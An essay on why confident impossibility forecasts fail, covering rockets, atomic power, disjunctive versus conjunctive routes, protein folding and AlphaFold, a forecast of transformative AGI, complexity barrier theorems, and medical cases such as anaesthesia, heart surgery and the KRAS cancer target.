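A real rocket needs more, because it also has to overcome gravity and air resistance on the way up, and its engines and empty tanks add to the mass it has to accelerate. But even Bickerton's own explosive would be enough in principle. The mathematician Fred Hoyle, in *Exploring the Solar System* (1950), called exhaust speed the "one overwhelming factor" in a rocket's performance. In the table, less than doubling the exhaust speed cuts the starting mass by a factor of eight.

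Bickerton may have meant a gun, however. He wrote of "shooting at the moon", and Kickshaws used the same calculation against a gun-fired shell, then discussed rockets separately. The gas behind a shell has to keep up with it along the barrel, so his assumption is much closer to the truth for a gun. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out another problem with guns in a paper reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*. The acceleration in a barrel of length L is V²/2L, so a barrel one kilometre long would press its passengers down with about 6,400 times their normal weight. If Bickerton meant a gun, he was right about it, but wrong to treat it as the only way to the Moon.

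Goddard (1919), in a paper for the Smithsonian Institution, had already calculated that a rocket made mostly of propellant could send a small mass beyond the Earth's attraction. In November of the year Bickerton wrote, the Evening Post's *Trip to the Moon* (1926) told New Zealand readers that a rocket might theoretically reach the Moon. In an interview with Daniel in *By Rocket to the Moon*, the French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie dismissed the idea of using a gun and explained that a rocket is different because it gets lighter as it burns.

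### Campbell's million tons

J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, calculated in the Philosophical Magazine in January 1941 that a rocket making a return trip to the Moon would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried. Arthur C. Clarke found no fault in the mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity near the ground.

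The Saturn V that launched Apollo 11 in 1969 weighed about 2,900 tons, and the capsule that came home weighed about 11,000 pounds. That is roughly a quarter of a ton per pound, so Campbell's figure was too high by a factor of nearly four million. (Clarke's own estimate in 1962, one ton per pound, was about four times too high.)

A modest mistake in the assumptions can produce an error this large because the rocket equation is exponential. A million tons per pound is a mass ratio of about 2 × 10⁹, or e^21.5. The Apollo ratio was about 600, or e^6.4, so Campbell's exponent was a little more than three times Apollo's. Anyone checking his paper would have learned more by assuming a faster climb than by rechecking the algebra. Apollo also saved weight by dropping empty stages, leaving its lander behind and using the Earth's atmosphere as a brake.

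Better figures were again available. *Just Moonshine*, a 1938 newspaper report, describes a British plan for a three-stage, 5,000-ton Moon ship with a 20-ton cabin. The plan was too optimistic about the cabin, but its total weight was within a factor of two of the Saturn V's. Campbell was also more cautious than his reputation suggests. Clarke quotes him calling negative predictions dangerous and concluding only that a newspaper had been "over-optimistic" in 1938 when it called a Moon flight less remote than television had seemed a century earlier. Even that conclusion was wrong, since the Moon landing came 31 years after the newspaper's remark.

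The astronomer William Pickering made a similar mistake about aeroplanes. A few years after the first flights, he reasoned that the power an aircraft needs grows with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles per hour, then 100 miles per hour would take 470 horsepower, which seemed out of reach. By the same rule, 440 miles per hour would take about 40,000 horsepower, but an Italian seaplane reached that speed in 1934 with about 3,000. The cube law holds for a given airframe, but designers kept reducing drag.

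A calculation can also fail because the goal changes. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. He let his listeners conclude that the tiny payload made it useless. Three months later the atomic bomb made a small payload worth sending. That December, Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, told the Senate that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". Clarke calls the subsequent American neglect of long-range rockets the greatest failure of nerve in history. But the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, nearly twelve years after Bush spoke, so "many years" was a fair description. Bush's further claim that people could leave such rockets out of their thinking was much worse, because the Soviet Union needed most of those years to build one.

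### Rutherford, Fermi and the neutron

Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Newspapers reported the talk in different words, so we can rely on "moonshine" but not on any exact sentence. Clarke doesn't use the word, and reports only that Rutherford often made fun of people who predicted atomic power.

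Good figures supported Rutherford's view. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy), while each proton carried about half a million. But only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split, so the experimenters had to put in about 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released, or about three million times as much.

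This sum assumes that every nuclear reaction needs its own accelerated particle. In 1932 James Chadwick, who also worked in Rutherford's laboratory, had discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being accelerated. The physicist Leo Szilard, by his own later account, read a report of Rutherford's talk and soon thought of a chain reaction, where one neutron sets off a reaction that releases further neutrons. Suppose each reaction leads on average to k more. If k is below one, a single starting neutron causes

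1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

reactions in total, which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. If k is one or more, the sum has no limit, and the cost of the first neutron no longer matters.

Szilard didn't know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found one by accident in December 1938, when they split uranium. A careful reader in 1933 could have known about the neutron and seen that Rutherford's figures covered only reactions that experimenters drive one at a time, but nobody could have known whether such an element existed. A confident forecast of atomic power within ten years would therefore have gone as far beyond the evidence as Rutherford's "moonshine" did.

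Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Szilard told this story many years later, so the wording is second-hand. In December 1942 Fermi himself started the first chain reaction, in Chicago. His estimate is weak evidence of bad judgement, because events given a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. His doubt also depended largely on how many neutrons each fission releases, which he and others measured within weeks. In his fire-alarm essay, Yudkowsky writes that Fermi later said fission power was fifty years away, but he admits that he didn't keep the citation, so it is best not to rely on that remark.

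### What kind of error, and how long a wait

The four main arguments failed in different ways, and the size of the error had little to do with how soon someone succeeded.

| Argument | Premise that failed | Kind of error | Was the correction in print? | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1903 | A man-carrying machine needs a new metal or force | Right physics, one design | Partly | 8 weeks to powered flight |
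| Rutherford, 1933 | Each reaction needs its own accelerated particle | Missing discovery | No | 9 years to a chain reaction |
| Campbell, 1941 | The rocket climbs slowly, by a costly path | Right physics, one design | Yes | 28 years to a Moon landing |
| Bickerton, 1926 | The fuel must escape too | Wrong physics, if he meant rockets | Yes | 33 years to a probe on the Moon |

Bickerton's argument was the easiest to refute, and success took longest. A reader who spotted his mistake in 1926 would have known that his argument didn't rule out a Moon rocket, but would have had no better idea of when one would succeed. Rutherford's argument was the best of the four for its time, and it failed within a decade. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that an argument for impossibility can be wrong even when success is not close. Even after a discovery, the date can depend on money. Clarke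 thought that without the war, people might have taken most of a century to harness fission, though he gives no argument for that figure.

Clarke's two classes fit Bickerton and Rutherford fairly well but Newcomb badly. Clarke calls Newcomb's mistake a failure of nerve because the means of flight were already at hand, but that was harder to see in 1901. Nobody had reliable wing data then, and Wilbur Wright, who knew the facts better than Newcomb did, was discouraged too. Newcomb also had plenty of imagination, as he thought physicists might one day learn to control gravity. He went wrong because he expected a great discovery and so took little interest in small improvements.

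### Testing Clarke's first law

According to Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, but "very probably wrong" to call something impossible. One small test of the second claim is to look at everything Newcomb ruled out in the writings that made him notorious, whether or not he turned out to be right.

He was wrong that a man-carrying aeroplane needed a new metal or force, that it could carry only its owner, and that it would hardly be faster than a train from Boston to New York. These were versions of one mistake, and he did much better on other subjects. He rightly sided with the scientists who thought it absurd to try to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky over Texas, in an experiment funded by Congress. He called it futile to build a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known substance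 would withstand the pressure, and nobody has built a practical one since. He doubted that airships would ever carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions, and apart from a few decades of Zeppelin services, they haven't. One scientist's opinions are a tiny sample, but "very probably wrong" describes only his opinions on aeroplanes.

The same essays offer some support for the other half of the law. Newcomb thought a steel or fabric airship at least 800 feet long might outrun the fastest ocean liner. The Hindenburg, finished in 1936, was 804 feet long and easily faster than any liner, though its frame was made of an aluminium alloy.

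Age doesn't explain much in these cases. Newcomb was 68 in 1903 and Bickerton was 84 in 1926, but Wilbur Wright was 34 when he made his pessimistic remark and Fermi was 37. Clarke jokes that "elderly" means over thirty in physics, but that definition would make the law cover nearly everyone. "Distinguished" doesn't fit Bickerton well. *A Belated Apology*, a newspaper interview with him at 83, describes how New Zealand had denounced him as an astronomical heretic. Te Ara, the New Zealand encyclopedia, reports that he ignored Rutherford's advice to re-examine his theory of colliding stars in light of newer knowledge. A proper test of the law would compare these forecasts with negative forecasts by young scientists, and Clarke offers none.

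The optimistic half is also hard to prove wrong, because "possible" has no deadline. Clarke goes further and claims that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it "greatly enough". No failure could disprove this, because one can always say, as with fusion power, that people didn't want it enough. His dated forecasts were easier to prove wrong. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* recalls that in 1963 he expected all serious astronomy to move to space or the Moon within a few generations, yet more than sixty years later astronomers are still building their largest telescopes on the ground. In the foreword to the 1999 edition of his book, reproduced in Arsov (2025), *Quotes*, Clarke admits that he hadn't foreseen that people would reach the Moon and then abandon it.

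## One blocked route and the other routes to the same goal

Newcomb and Bickerton each found a real obstacle on one route to a goal and concluded that nobody would reach the goal. In his 2014 essay on technology forecasting, Gwern argues that critics do this constantly because they ask whether a system might fail and stop once they find one way it could. He says forecasters should instead keep looking for any system that works.

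Suppose a design needs part C, which needs part B, which needs part A. If nobody can build A, the design fails, but somebody may still reach the goal by replacing A or choosing a design that never needed it. The original design is conjunctive, meaning that every part has to work. Gwern thinks most technology goals are disjunctive, meaning that any one working route is enough. For instance, physicists could correctly say that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but computers kept shrinking because engineers switched to transistors. Similarly, if a virtual-reality headset needs more detail than graphics chips can draw, its designers can draw full detail only where the eye is looking.

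### How much the extra routes help

If n independent routes each have a chance p of working, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five routes at 10% each give 41%. A critic who examined one route carefully and stopped there would say 10%.

The chance that at least one route succeeds depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. Suppose instead that all five share a bottleneck, with a 20% chance that anyone clears it, and that each route then has a separate 50% chance of success. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%.

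| Number of routes | Independent routes | Routes with a shared bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |

Failures on several routes help show whether the routes are independent or share a bottleneck, which nobody could learn from studying a single route, however closely. If the first four routes have failed, the fifth still has a 10% chance of success if the routes are independent, but less than 1% if they share a bottleneck, because four failures make it likely that nobody has cleared it. So a forecaster who hears that a field has many approaches should ask what they have in common, especially if several have already failed.

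Extra routes also cost money. If a route has a 10% chance of success with the whole budget but only 3% with a fifth of it, splitting the budget among five independent routes gives a 14% chance that at least one succeeds, which is only slightly better than funding one route fully.

### Five ways to make a bomb's explosive

Gwern's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A uranium bomb needs the isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In the spring of 1942 the project's scientists were considering three ways to separate it: spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, pumping the gas through porous barriers, and bending beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. They could also avoid separation by making plutonium, which works in a bomb too, in either of two kinds of reactor, one using graphite to slow the neutrons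 and the other heavy water. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, reported in May that the five methods looked about equally promising, and the planning committee recommended pursuing them all.

The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge within months and kept heavy water only as a reserve. It built the gas-barrier plant before anyone had a barrier good enough to put in it. The magnet plant needed more copper than wartime industry could spare, so the engineers borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to make the coils. In 1944 the project added a sixth method, thermal diffusion, which could raise the share of uranium-235 only to a little under 0.9%. That was still useful because the operators combined the once-competing methods, feeding each uranium plant's output into the next. The project also made plutonium in graphite reactors. In 1944 physicists found that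 this plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple gun-like bomb they had planned, so they switched to compressing it with explosives. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

A critic could have found a serious obstacle on every one of these routes, and would have been right about the centrifuge. But the routes shared a bottleneck, because they all depended on an explosive chain reaction working in an amount of material small enough for an aircraft to carry. If the reaction had needed a hundred tons, building more separation plants would not have made the bomb light enough to carry.

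The German programme's physicists, by contrast, gave up on graphite, largely because of measurements on impure samples. They then depended on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, which saboteurs and bombers put out of action in 1943. The programme was also far too small to build a bomb during the war, so the loss of heavy water doesn't fully explain its failure.

Gwern also cites Apollo, which fits less well. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon but built only the one it chose in 1962. Both programmes are also famous because they succeeded. Researchers have tried a comparable variety of routes to fusion power since the 1950s, including several shapes of magnetic bottle and, later, lasers, but none has yet led to a working power station. The designs differ, but all must keep very hot fuel together for long enough, which looks like a shared bottleneck.

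### A proof about protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades biologists wanted a program that could predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Gwern uses this problem to show how someone can wrongly conclude from a correct theorem about difficulty that nobody will ever solve the problem well.

The simplest reason for despair is the number of shapes a protein could take. Karplus (1997) gives an illustrative figure of about 10⁷⁰ shapes for a chain of 100 amino acids. Searching them at random, at 10⁻¹¹ seconds each, would take about 10⁵² years. Real proteins usually fold in milliseconds to seconds, so they can't be searching at random.

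Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, called it a fallacy to infer that a problem is hard from the number of possible answers. There are enormous numbers of candidates both for a path that uses every road on a map exactly once and for a circuit that visits every town exactly once. Euler found a fast method for the first problem in the eighteenth century, while the second is NP-complete. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all of them, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. "Efficient" here means that the running time is guaranteed, for every input, to grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

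Ngo and Marks then looked for a real proof of difficulty. They started from an NP-complete problem called PARTITION, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They turned each list into an idealised carbon chain:

1. Each number becomes a stiff section of chain with a length proportional to it.
2. The joints between sections can twist into any of three equally good positions.
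3. The two ends of the chain sit so far apart that it has to stretch out fully, which leaves each section only two directions to lean in.
4. The chain reaches its far end only if the sections leaning one way have the same total length as those leaning the other way.

The numbers 1, 3 and 2 can be split into two groups with equal sums, because 3 = 1 + 2. So a program that efficiently found the lowest-energy shape of every such chain would also solve PARTITION efficiently. Finding that shape is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

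The proof is limited because its hard cases are chains far longer than any molecule. PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are huge (for modest ones, filling in a table of reachable sums solves it quickly), and the proof turns a thirty-digit number into a section with around 10³⁰ bonds. It measures the size of a problem by the number of flexible joints, though Ngo and Marks acknowledged that chain length might be a better measure. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved a hardness result that does use chain length, for a simplified protein on a cubic grid.

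Ngo and Marks concluded that an efficient method for real proteins would have to exploit a property missing from the idealised chains they studied, and suggested the tight packing of atoms in proteins as a candidate. They also noted that the standard method for linear programming, a common type of planning problem, was very slow in the worst case but routinely solved large problems in practice.

### From the slow years to AlphaFold

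Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction programs every two years in a contest called CASP. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes how entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out or will soon work out, and typically have three weeks to submit predictions. The hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure. The main score, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of the chain's central carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is about the width of an atom) of their true positions. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its atoms within those distances scores 70.

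According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, the accuracy of protein structure prediction rose slowly between the mid-1990s and 2016, mostly for moderately difficult proteins, with little progress on the difficult ones. In 2007 a journal asked a group of biophysicists when the folding problem would be solved. In *The protein folding problem*, Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2007) gave no date, but argued that the field had already solved the central questions of principle. Programs could often predict the structures of small proteins, up to about 90 amino acids long, to within 2 to 6 ångströms. This was far better than anyone had expected twenty years earlier, when the problem "looked impossible". The programs still mostly could not predict the structures of large proteins with several parts or proteins embedded in membranes.

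In free modelling, the best team's median GDT_TS was around 40 in 2016. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered the contest. Its AlphaFold scored a little under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all categories was 92, and scientists generally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. *Protein Structure Prediction* uses another scale, where 1 is a perfect match, and reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 on free-modelling targets in 2020, against 0.61 for the next-best group it lists. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess that year's contest, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Someone extrapolating from the 1994 to 2016 trend would have expected this result much later.

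The hardness proofs are still correct, but they concern methods that find the exact lowest-energy shape of every chain in some model, including contrived chains. Biologists wanted shapes accurate enough to use for proteins that exist, which are an unusual sample because evolution tends to remove chains that don't fold reliably. AlphaFold 2 also avoided searching for an energy minimum by learning from known structures and from comparisons of related proteins in different species. When amino acids at two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, those positions probably touch in the folded protein.

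In 1992, even someone who understood the gap between the proof and the goal would still have found it hard to predict when this would happen. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 experimental structures, and the public database held only about a thousand in 1992. The new route depended on decades of laboratory work by people who were mostly pursuing other aims.

Dill and colleagues divided the folding problem into three questions: which forces determine a protein's final shape, how to predict that shape by computer, and how the protein reaches it so fast. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the second. Some researchers had hoped to solve it by answering the third, learning how proteins fold and then writing a fast program to imitate them, but AlphaFold 2 succeeded without that understanding. A predicted shape doesn't show the order in which a chain folds, or explain why one mutation slows the folding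 and another doesn't. Predicting how proteins move between several shapes, or what the many proteins with no fixed shape do, is also much less settled. A forecast that "protein folding" would still be unsolved in 2020 was therefore right or wrong depending on which of these problems the forecaster meant.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

One can also go wrong by dividing a goal into steps and multiplying. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered this kind of conjunctive forecast in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest set a high bar, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which is more than AI has to do to rival the industrial revolution. They gave ten steps these probabilities:

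| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
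| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

No number in the table looks extreme, but their product is very sensitive to all of them. Halving the doubt at each step (so 60% becomes 80%, 40% becomes 70%, and so on) raises the product from 0.4% to 12%.

Critics replied that this was a case of the "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for listing so many stages that almost anything comes out improbable. A well-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican nominee, which he got by multiplying six stages at 50% each. Trump won the nomination the next year. But one miss doesn't discredit the method. Businesses multiply the rates at which customers get through each stage of a sale, and the results are usually good, because every sale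 has to go through those stages and the firm has measured the rates.

There are really two objections here, and the authors have a good answer to only one of them. The first is that the steps are correlated. A world that has invented the algorithms will probably spend more on chips, so multiplying the separate chances of each would give too low a figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities are conditional, so that each assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. This is the right way to do it, since for any three events

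P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

holds exactly, however correlated they are. Sanders wrote in an online discussion of the paper that without the earlier steps, their figure for chips and power would be far lower than 46%.

However, a conditional world is hard to imagine thoroughly, and even careful forecasters can assume without noticing that present conditions still hold in it. The paper's figure for war depends largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. But an earlier step assumes that chip production has grown massively, probably in many countries, so Taiwan would matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have anchored too much on where factories are today.

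The second objection is that the steps may not all be necessary. Conditional probabilities give the correct chance that all ten steps happen, but they leave out the chance of reaching the goal some other way. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%, because a high value for one makes up for a low value for another. Several of the ten steps can make up for each other in the same way. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and better software can work with clumsier robots. Christiano also thought that AI that automated research could make the remaining steps happen sooner, even if it was still bad at physical work.

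The list also includes five ways for events to push progress off course and none for events to push it back on. Suppose that an international race, an investment boom and discoveries by expensive early AGI each have a 5% chance of making up for whatever is missing. The total then rises to about 14.5%, or to 3.3% if each chance is only 1%. Sanders agreed that the paper hadn't assigned probability to such scenarios and said it was very reasonable to do so. These percentages are as much guesses as the original ones, and 5% may well be too high, since a world decades behind schedule would have to speed up enormously to catch up. But the omitted routes need to add only 0.6 percentage points in total to make the paper's title wrong.

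Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of the danger. They cite Gwern's essay, discuss parallel paths, and include an appendix on why giving 0.4% is less confident than it seems. They also put the chance by 2100 at 41%, so they did not consider the goal impossible. Their high bar also supports their estimate, because it makes robots, for instance, closer to a true requirement. Still, 0.4% is best read as an estimate for one fairly specific path. It is too low as an estimate for the goal, and the paper gives no way to calculate by how much.

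This doesn't make the optimist's arithmetic safer. Someone who lists thirty independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, gets a 96% chance that at least one will work, and it is about as easy to think of thirty routes as of ten obstacles.

### When a negative argument covers every route

A physical law can rule out every route to a goal at once, as it does for perpetual motion machines, because it applies to the goal itself rather than to a particular method. Full sunlight delivers about one kilowatt to each square metre of ground, so no solar panel lying there can produce two kilowatts per square metre, whatever its material. This limit does not apply to other ways of making electricity, so one has to define the goal exactly.

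Another kind of argument shows that the necessary information no longer exists. Suppose someone encrypts a message by adding a random key as long as the message, uses the key once and destroys every copy. Every possible message of that length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so no computer or new mathematics can pick out the right one. The RSA message from 1977 also looked like a string of digits that nobody could read, but the published numbers determined it completely and the only obstacle was factoring.

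Gwern applies the same test to cryonics. A valid argument against it would show that the information in a brain is gone within minutes or hours of death. It isn't valid to multiply a 10% chance of dying in a hospital by a 10% chance of prompt preservation and several similar figures. People who die elsewhere might still be preserved, and nobody knows how prompt the preservation has to be.

The remaining case is the shared bottleneck discussed earlier, a single step that every route has to pass through. This is the weakest of these arguments, because a step that looks unavoidable may turn out to be avoidable.

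### What barrier theorems rule out

Mathematicians sometimes prove that a family of methods can't solve a problem. The best-known examples concern P versus NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an "oracle", a device that answers questions of some fixed type in one step. Most proof methods of the time worked the same way with or without an oracle. The three built one oracle so powerful that checking an answer is no easier than finding one, which makes P and NP equal. They built another that makes P and NP differ, by hiding an answer that takes one question to confirm and an enormous number to find. A method that ignores oracles would lead to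 the same conclusion in both cases and be wrong in one of them, so no such method can settle P versus NP.

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a second barrier. Many proofs that a function is hard to compute rely on a property that most functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that is fairly quick to test for. Such a test would also distinguish the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, which are easy to compute but look random, from truly random ones. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no proof of this type can show that P and NP differ.

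Neither theorem ruled out new methods, and some soon appeared. Around 1990 researchers learned to turn logical formulas into polynomials, and they used this technique to prove major results that the first barrier would have blocked. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved that this technique can't settle P versus NP either. Two years later Ryan Williams proved a more modest result about the limits of certain circuits, using a method that avoids all three barriers.

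A barrier theorem is much better evidence than a long list of failed attempts, because it also covers attempts nobody has made yet. It rules out certain methods but doesn't show when someone will find a new one. In the earlier model with one missing tool, the theorem sets the hazard rate with present tools to zero, which hardly matters if the missing tool arrives quickly. Even if that tool arrives at a rate of only 1% a year, the chance of a solution within 20 years falls only from 17% to 14%.

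### How Gwern's bet stands

Gwern applied his own argument to two ways of producing human genomes optimised for chosen traits. Iterated embryo selection would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, make embryos, pick the best, take stem cells from those and repeat. He thought this was close to conjunctive, because there was probably only one effective way to make the eggs and sperm. Genome synthesis would write the whole DNA sequence chemically, and chemists have many ways of joining DNA. He wrote that embryo selection had a considerable head start, but "my money is on genome synthesis at the moment". He named no date or stake, so nobody can score the bet exactly.

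By the end of 2025 neither method had worked in humans, and embryo selection was arguably still ahead. In 2016 Japanese researchers had grown mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory and got healthy pups from them, while nobody had yet synthesized the whole genome of any mammal. The largest comparable project had just finished the last redesigned chromosome of yeast, whose genome is about 250 times smaller than ours. In June 2025 the charity Wellcome gave £10 million to a British project to build a single human chromosome.

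The bottleneck in embryo selection may also be less strict than Gwern thought. In September 2025 a team in Oregon reported putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and getting the nuclei to discard about half of their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. The resulting embryos all had chromosomal abnormalities, but the technique is a second candidate for a step where Gwern expected only one. Genome synthesis has a different bottleneck. However chemists make the three billion bases of DNA, somebody still has to get them into a cell, with the chemical marks that an embryo needs, and have that cell develop normally.

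## Treatments once thought out of reach, and cures promised too soon

Some medical forecasters have been too pessimistic, as some in engineering have, and probably more have been too optimistic. Medical forecasts are fairly easy to check because trials and approvals have dates. Like the engineering cases, the famous medical ones are not a representative sample, but they show what each forecaster assumed and how long the wait was.

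### Ether and the sutured heart

In 1839 the French surgeon Alfred Velpeau called painless surgery "a chimera which it is not permitted to pursue at this day". *Carte-de-Visite of Velpeau by Reutlinger* (Bause, 2015) gives this translation and reports that Velpeau eventually changed his mind after October 1846, when the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston. The French text in Velpeau's *Nouveaux éléments de médecine opératoire* does not contain the word "forever", though popular versions of the passage have him say that knife and pain must "forever" go together in the patient's mind. He was describing surgery as it stood, but he also told surgeons to stop looking for anything better.

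Velpeau had gone through the methods he knew of, including a tight strap above the cut, pressure on the nerves, and mesmerism, whose apparent successes he put down to fraud or stoicism. He also mentioned a "M. Hirckman", who held that surgeons could do the largest operations painlessly if patients breathed a stupefying gas. This was the English doctor Henry Hill Hickman, so Velpeau's list included the right kind of method. In fairness to Velpeau, Hickman had mainly used carbon dioxide, which he tested on animals and which made them insensible by half suffocating them.

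Chemists had known ether since the sixteenth century, and Humphry Davy had suggested nitrous oxide for surgery in 1800, so anesthesia didn't require a new substance. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, first operated on a patient under ether in 1842, three years after Velpeau's book. But he didn't publish until 1849, so leading surgeons surveyed in 1845 would probably have reported no progress.

The British surgeon Stephen Paget went further than Velpeau by explicitly ruling out help from future discoveries. He wrote in 1896, in a passage that Time quotes, that heart surgery had "probably reached the limits set by Nature", and that "no new method, and no new discovery" could overcome the difficulties of a heart wound. He knew that surgeons had stitched animals' hearts but could find no attempt on a person. Axel Cappelen had tried it in Norway in 1895, but his patient died. Ludwig Rehn succeeded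 in Frankfurt in September 1896, using a fine needle and silk thread and placing his stitches as the heart relaxed between beats.

By 1907 Rehn had counted 124 recorded operations on heart wounds, and 40% of the patients had recovered. Surgeons presumably reported their successes more readily than their failures, so the true recovery rate was probably lower. *Cardioplegia between Evolution and Revolution* calls it highly debatable whether Theodor Billroth, a famous Viennese surgeon, made the often-quoted remark that anyone who stitched a heart would lose his colleagues' respect.

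Surgeons took much longer to learn to open the heart and repair it. The surgeon needs a still heart without blood in it, so something else has to pump the patient's blood and supply it with oxygen. According to *A Brief History of Cardiothoracic Surgical Critical Care Medicine*, the greatest obstacle was the lack of an artificial oxygenator. John Gibbon was a young research fellow when he had the idea for a heart-lung machine, after a patient died of a clot in the lungs. *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* dates his first success to 6 May 1953, after 23 years of work. Three of his first four patients died, and he stopped operating with the machine, but a team at the Mayo Clinic modified his design and began using it in 1955.

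Paget was wrong within months about stitching a heart wound, but he could have correctly predicted that it would be fifty years before anyone opened a heart and repaired it in full view.

### KRAS, the "undruggable" protein

In 1982 researchers found that some human tumours carry mutated versions of the RAS genes, a family first identified in viruses that cause cancer in rats. The protein made by one of these genes, KRAS, works as a switch that is on while it holds a small molecule called GTP and turns off by cutting the GTP down to GDP. Mutations, most often at the twelfth position in the protein, leave it on, so the cell keeps receiving a signal to grow. More than 90% of pancreatic tumours have a RAS mutation.

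Biologists therefore had an excellent target in 1982, but chemists had no way to hit it. One reason was how tightly KRAS holds GTP. Many cancer drugs block a protein by taking the place of the small molecule it normally holds. Let K be the concentration at which a molecule fills half of the available sites, so that a small K means tight binding. The drug and the natural molecule then fill equal numbers of sites when

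(drug concentration) / K of the drug = (natural concentration) / K of the natural molecule

For a typical target of such drugs, the right-hand side is around 100. A drug at a concentration of one micromolar then needs a K of about 10 nanomolar, which chemists often achieve. For KRAS, a cell contains roughly 0.5 millimolar of GTP and K is around 10 picomolar, so the right-hand side is about 50 million. A drug at the same concentration would have to bind about 500,000 times more tightly, which is far beyond what chemists normally achieve.

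The other reason was the protein's shape. Brian Wolpin, an oncologist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, calls KRAS "a bit of a round ball" in an interview with Wahner (2026, *Daraxonrasib’s Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition*). Its surface is relatively smooth, so a drug has little to bind to.

In the 1990s drug companies tried to get round both problems by blocking the enzyme that attaches a fatty tail to KRAS, which needs the tail to anchor it to the cell's membrane. But when that enzyme is blocked, a second one can attach a similar tail. In a trial of 688 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer, reported in 2004, median survival was 193 days with one of these drugs and 182 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People now tell the story of KRAS as one of mistaken pessimism, but it also includes a decade of too much optimism about these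 drugs.

In 2013, a group led by Kevan Shokat at the University of California, San Francisco published a way to target KRAS. One KRAS mutation, called G12C, puts a cysteine at position 12, and cysteine has a reactive sulphur atom. The group tested 480 small compounds that could attach to that sulphur. With one of the successful compounds attached, they saw a pocket in KRAS that was missing from earlier structures because it opens only when something fills it. A drug that bonds permanently to the sulphur also doesn't have to compete with GTP.

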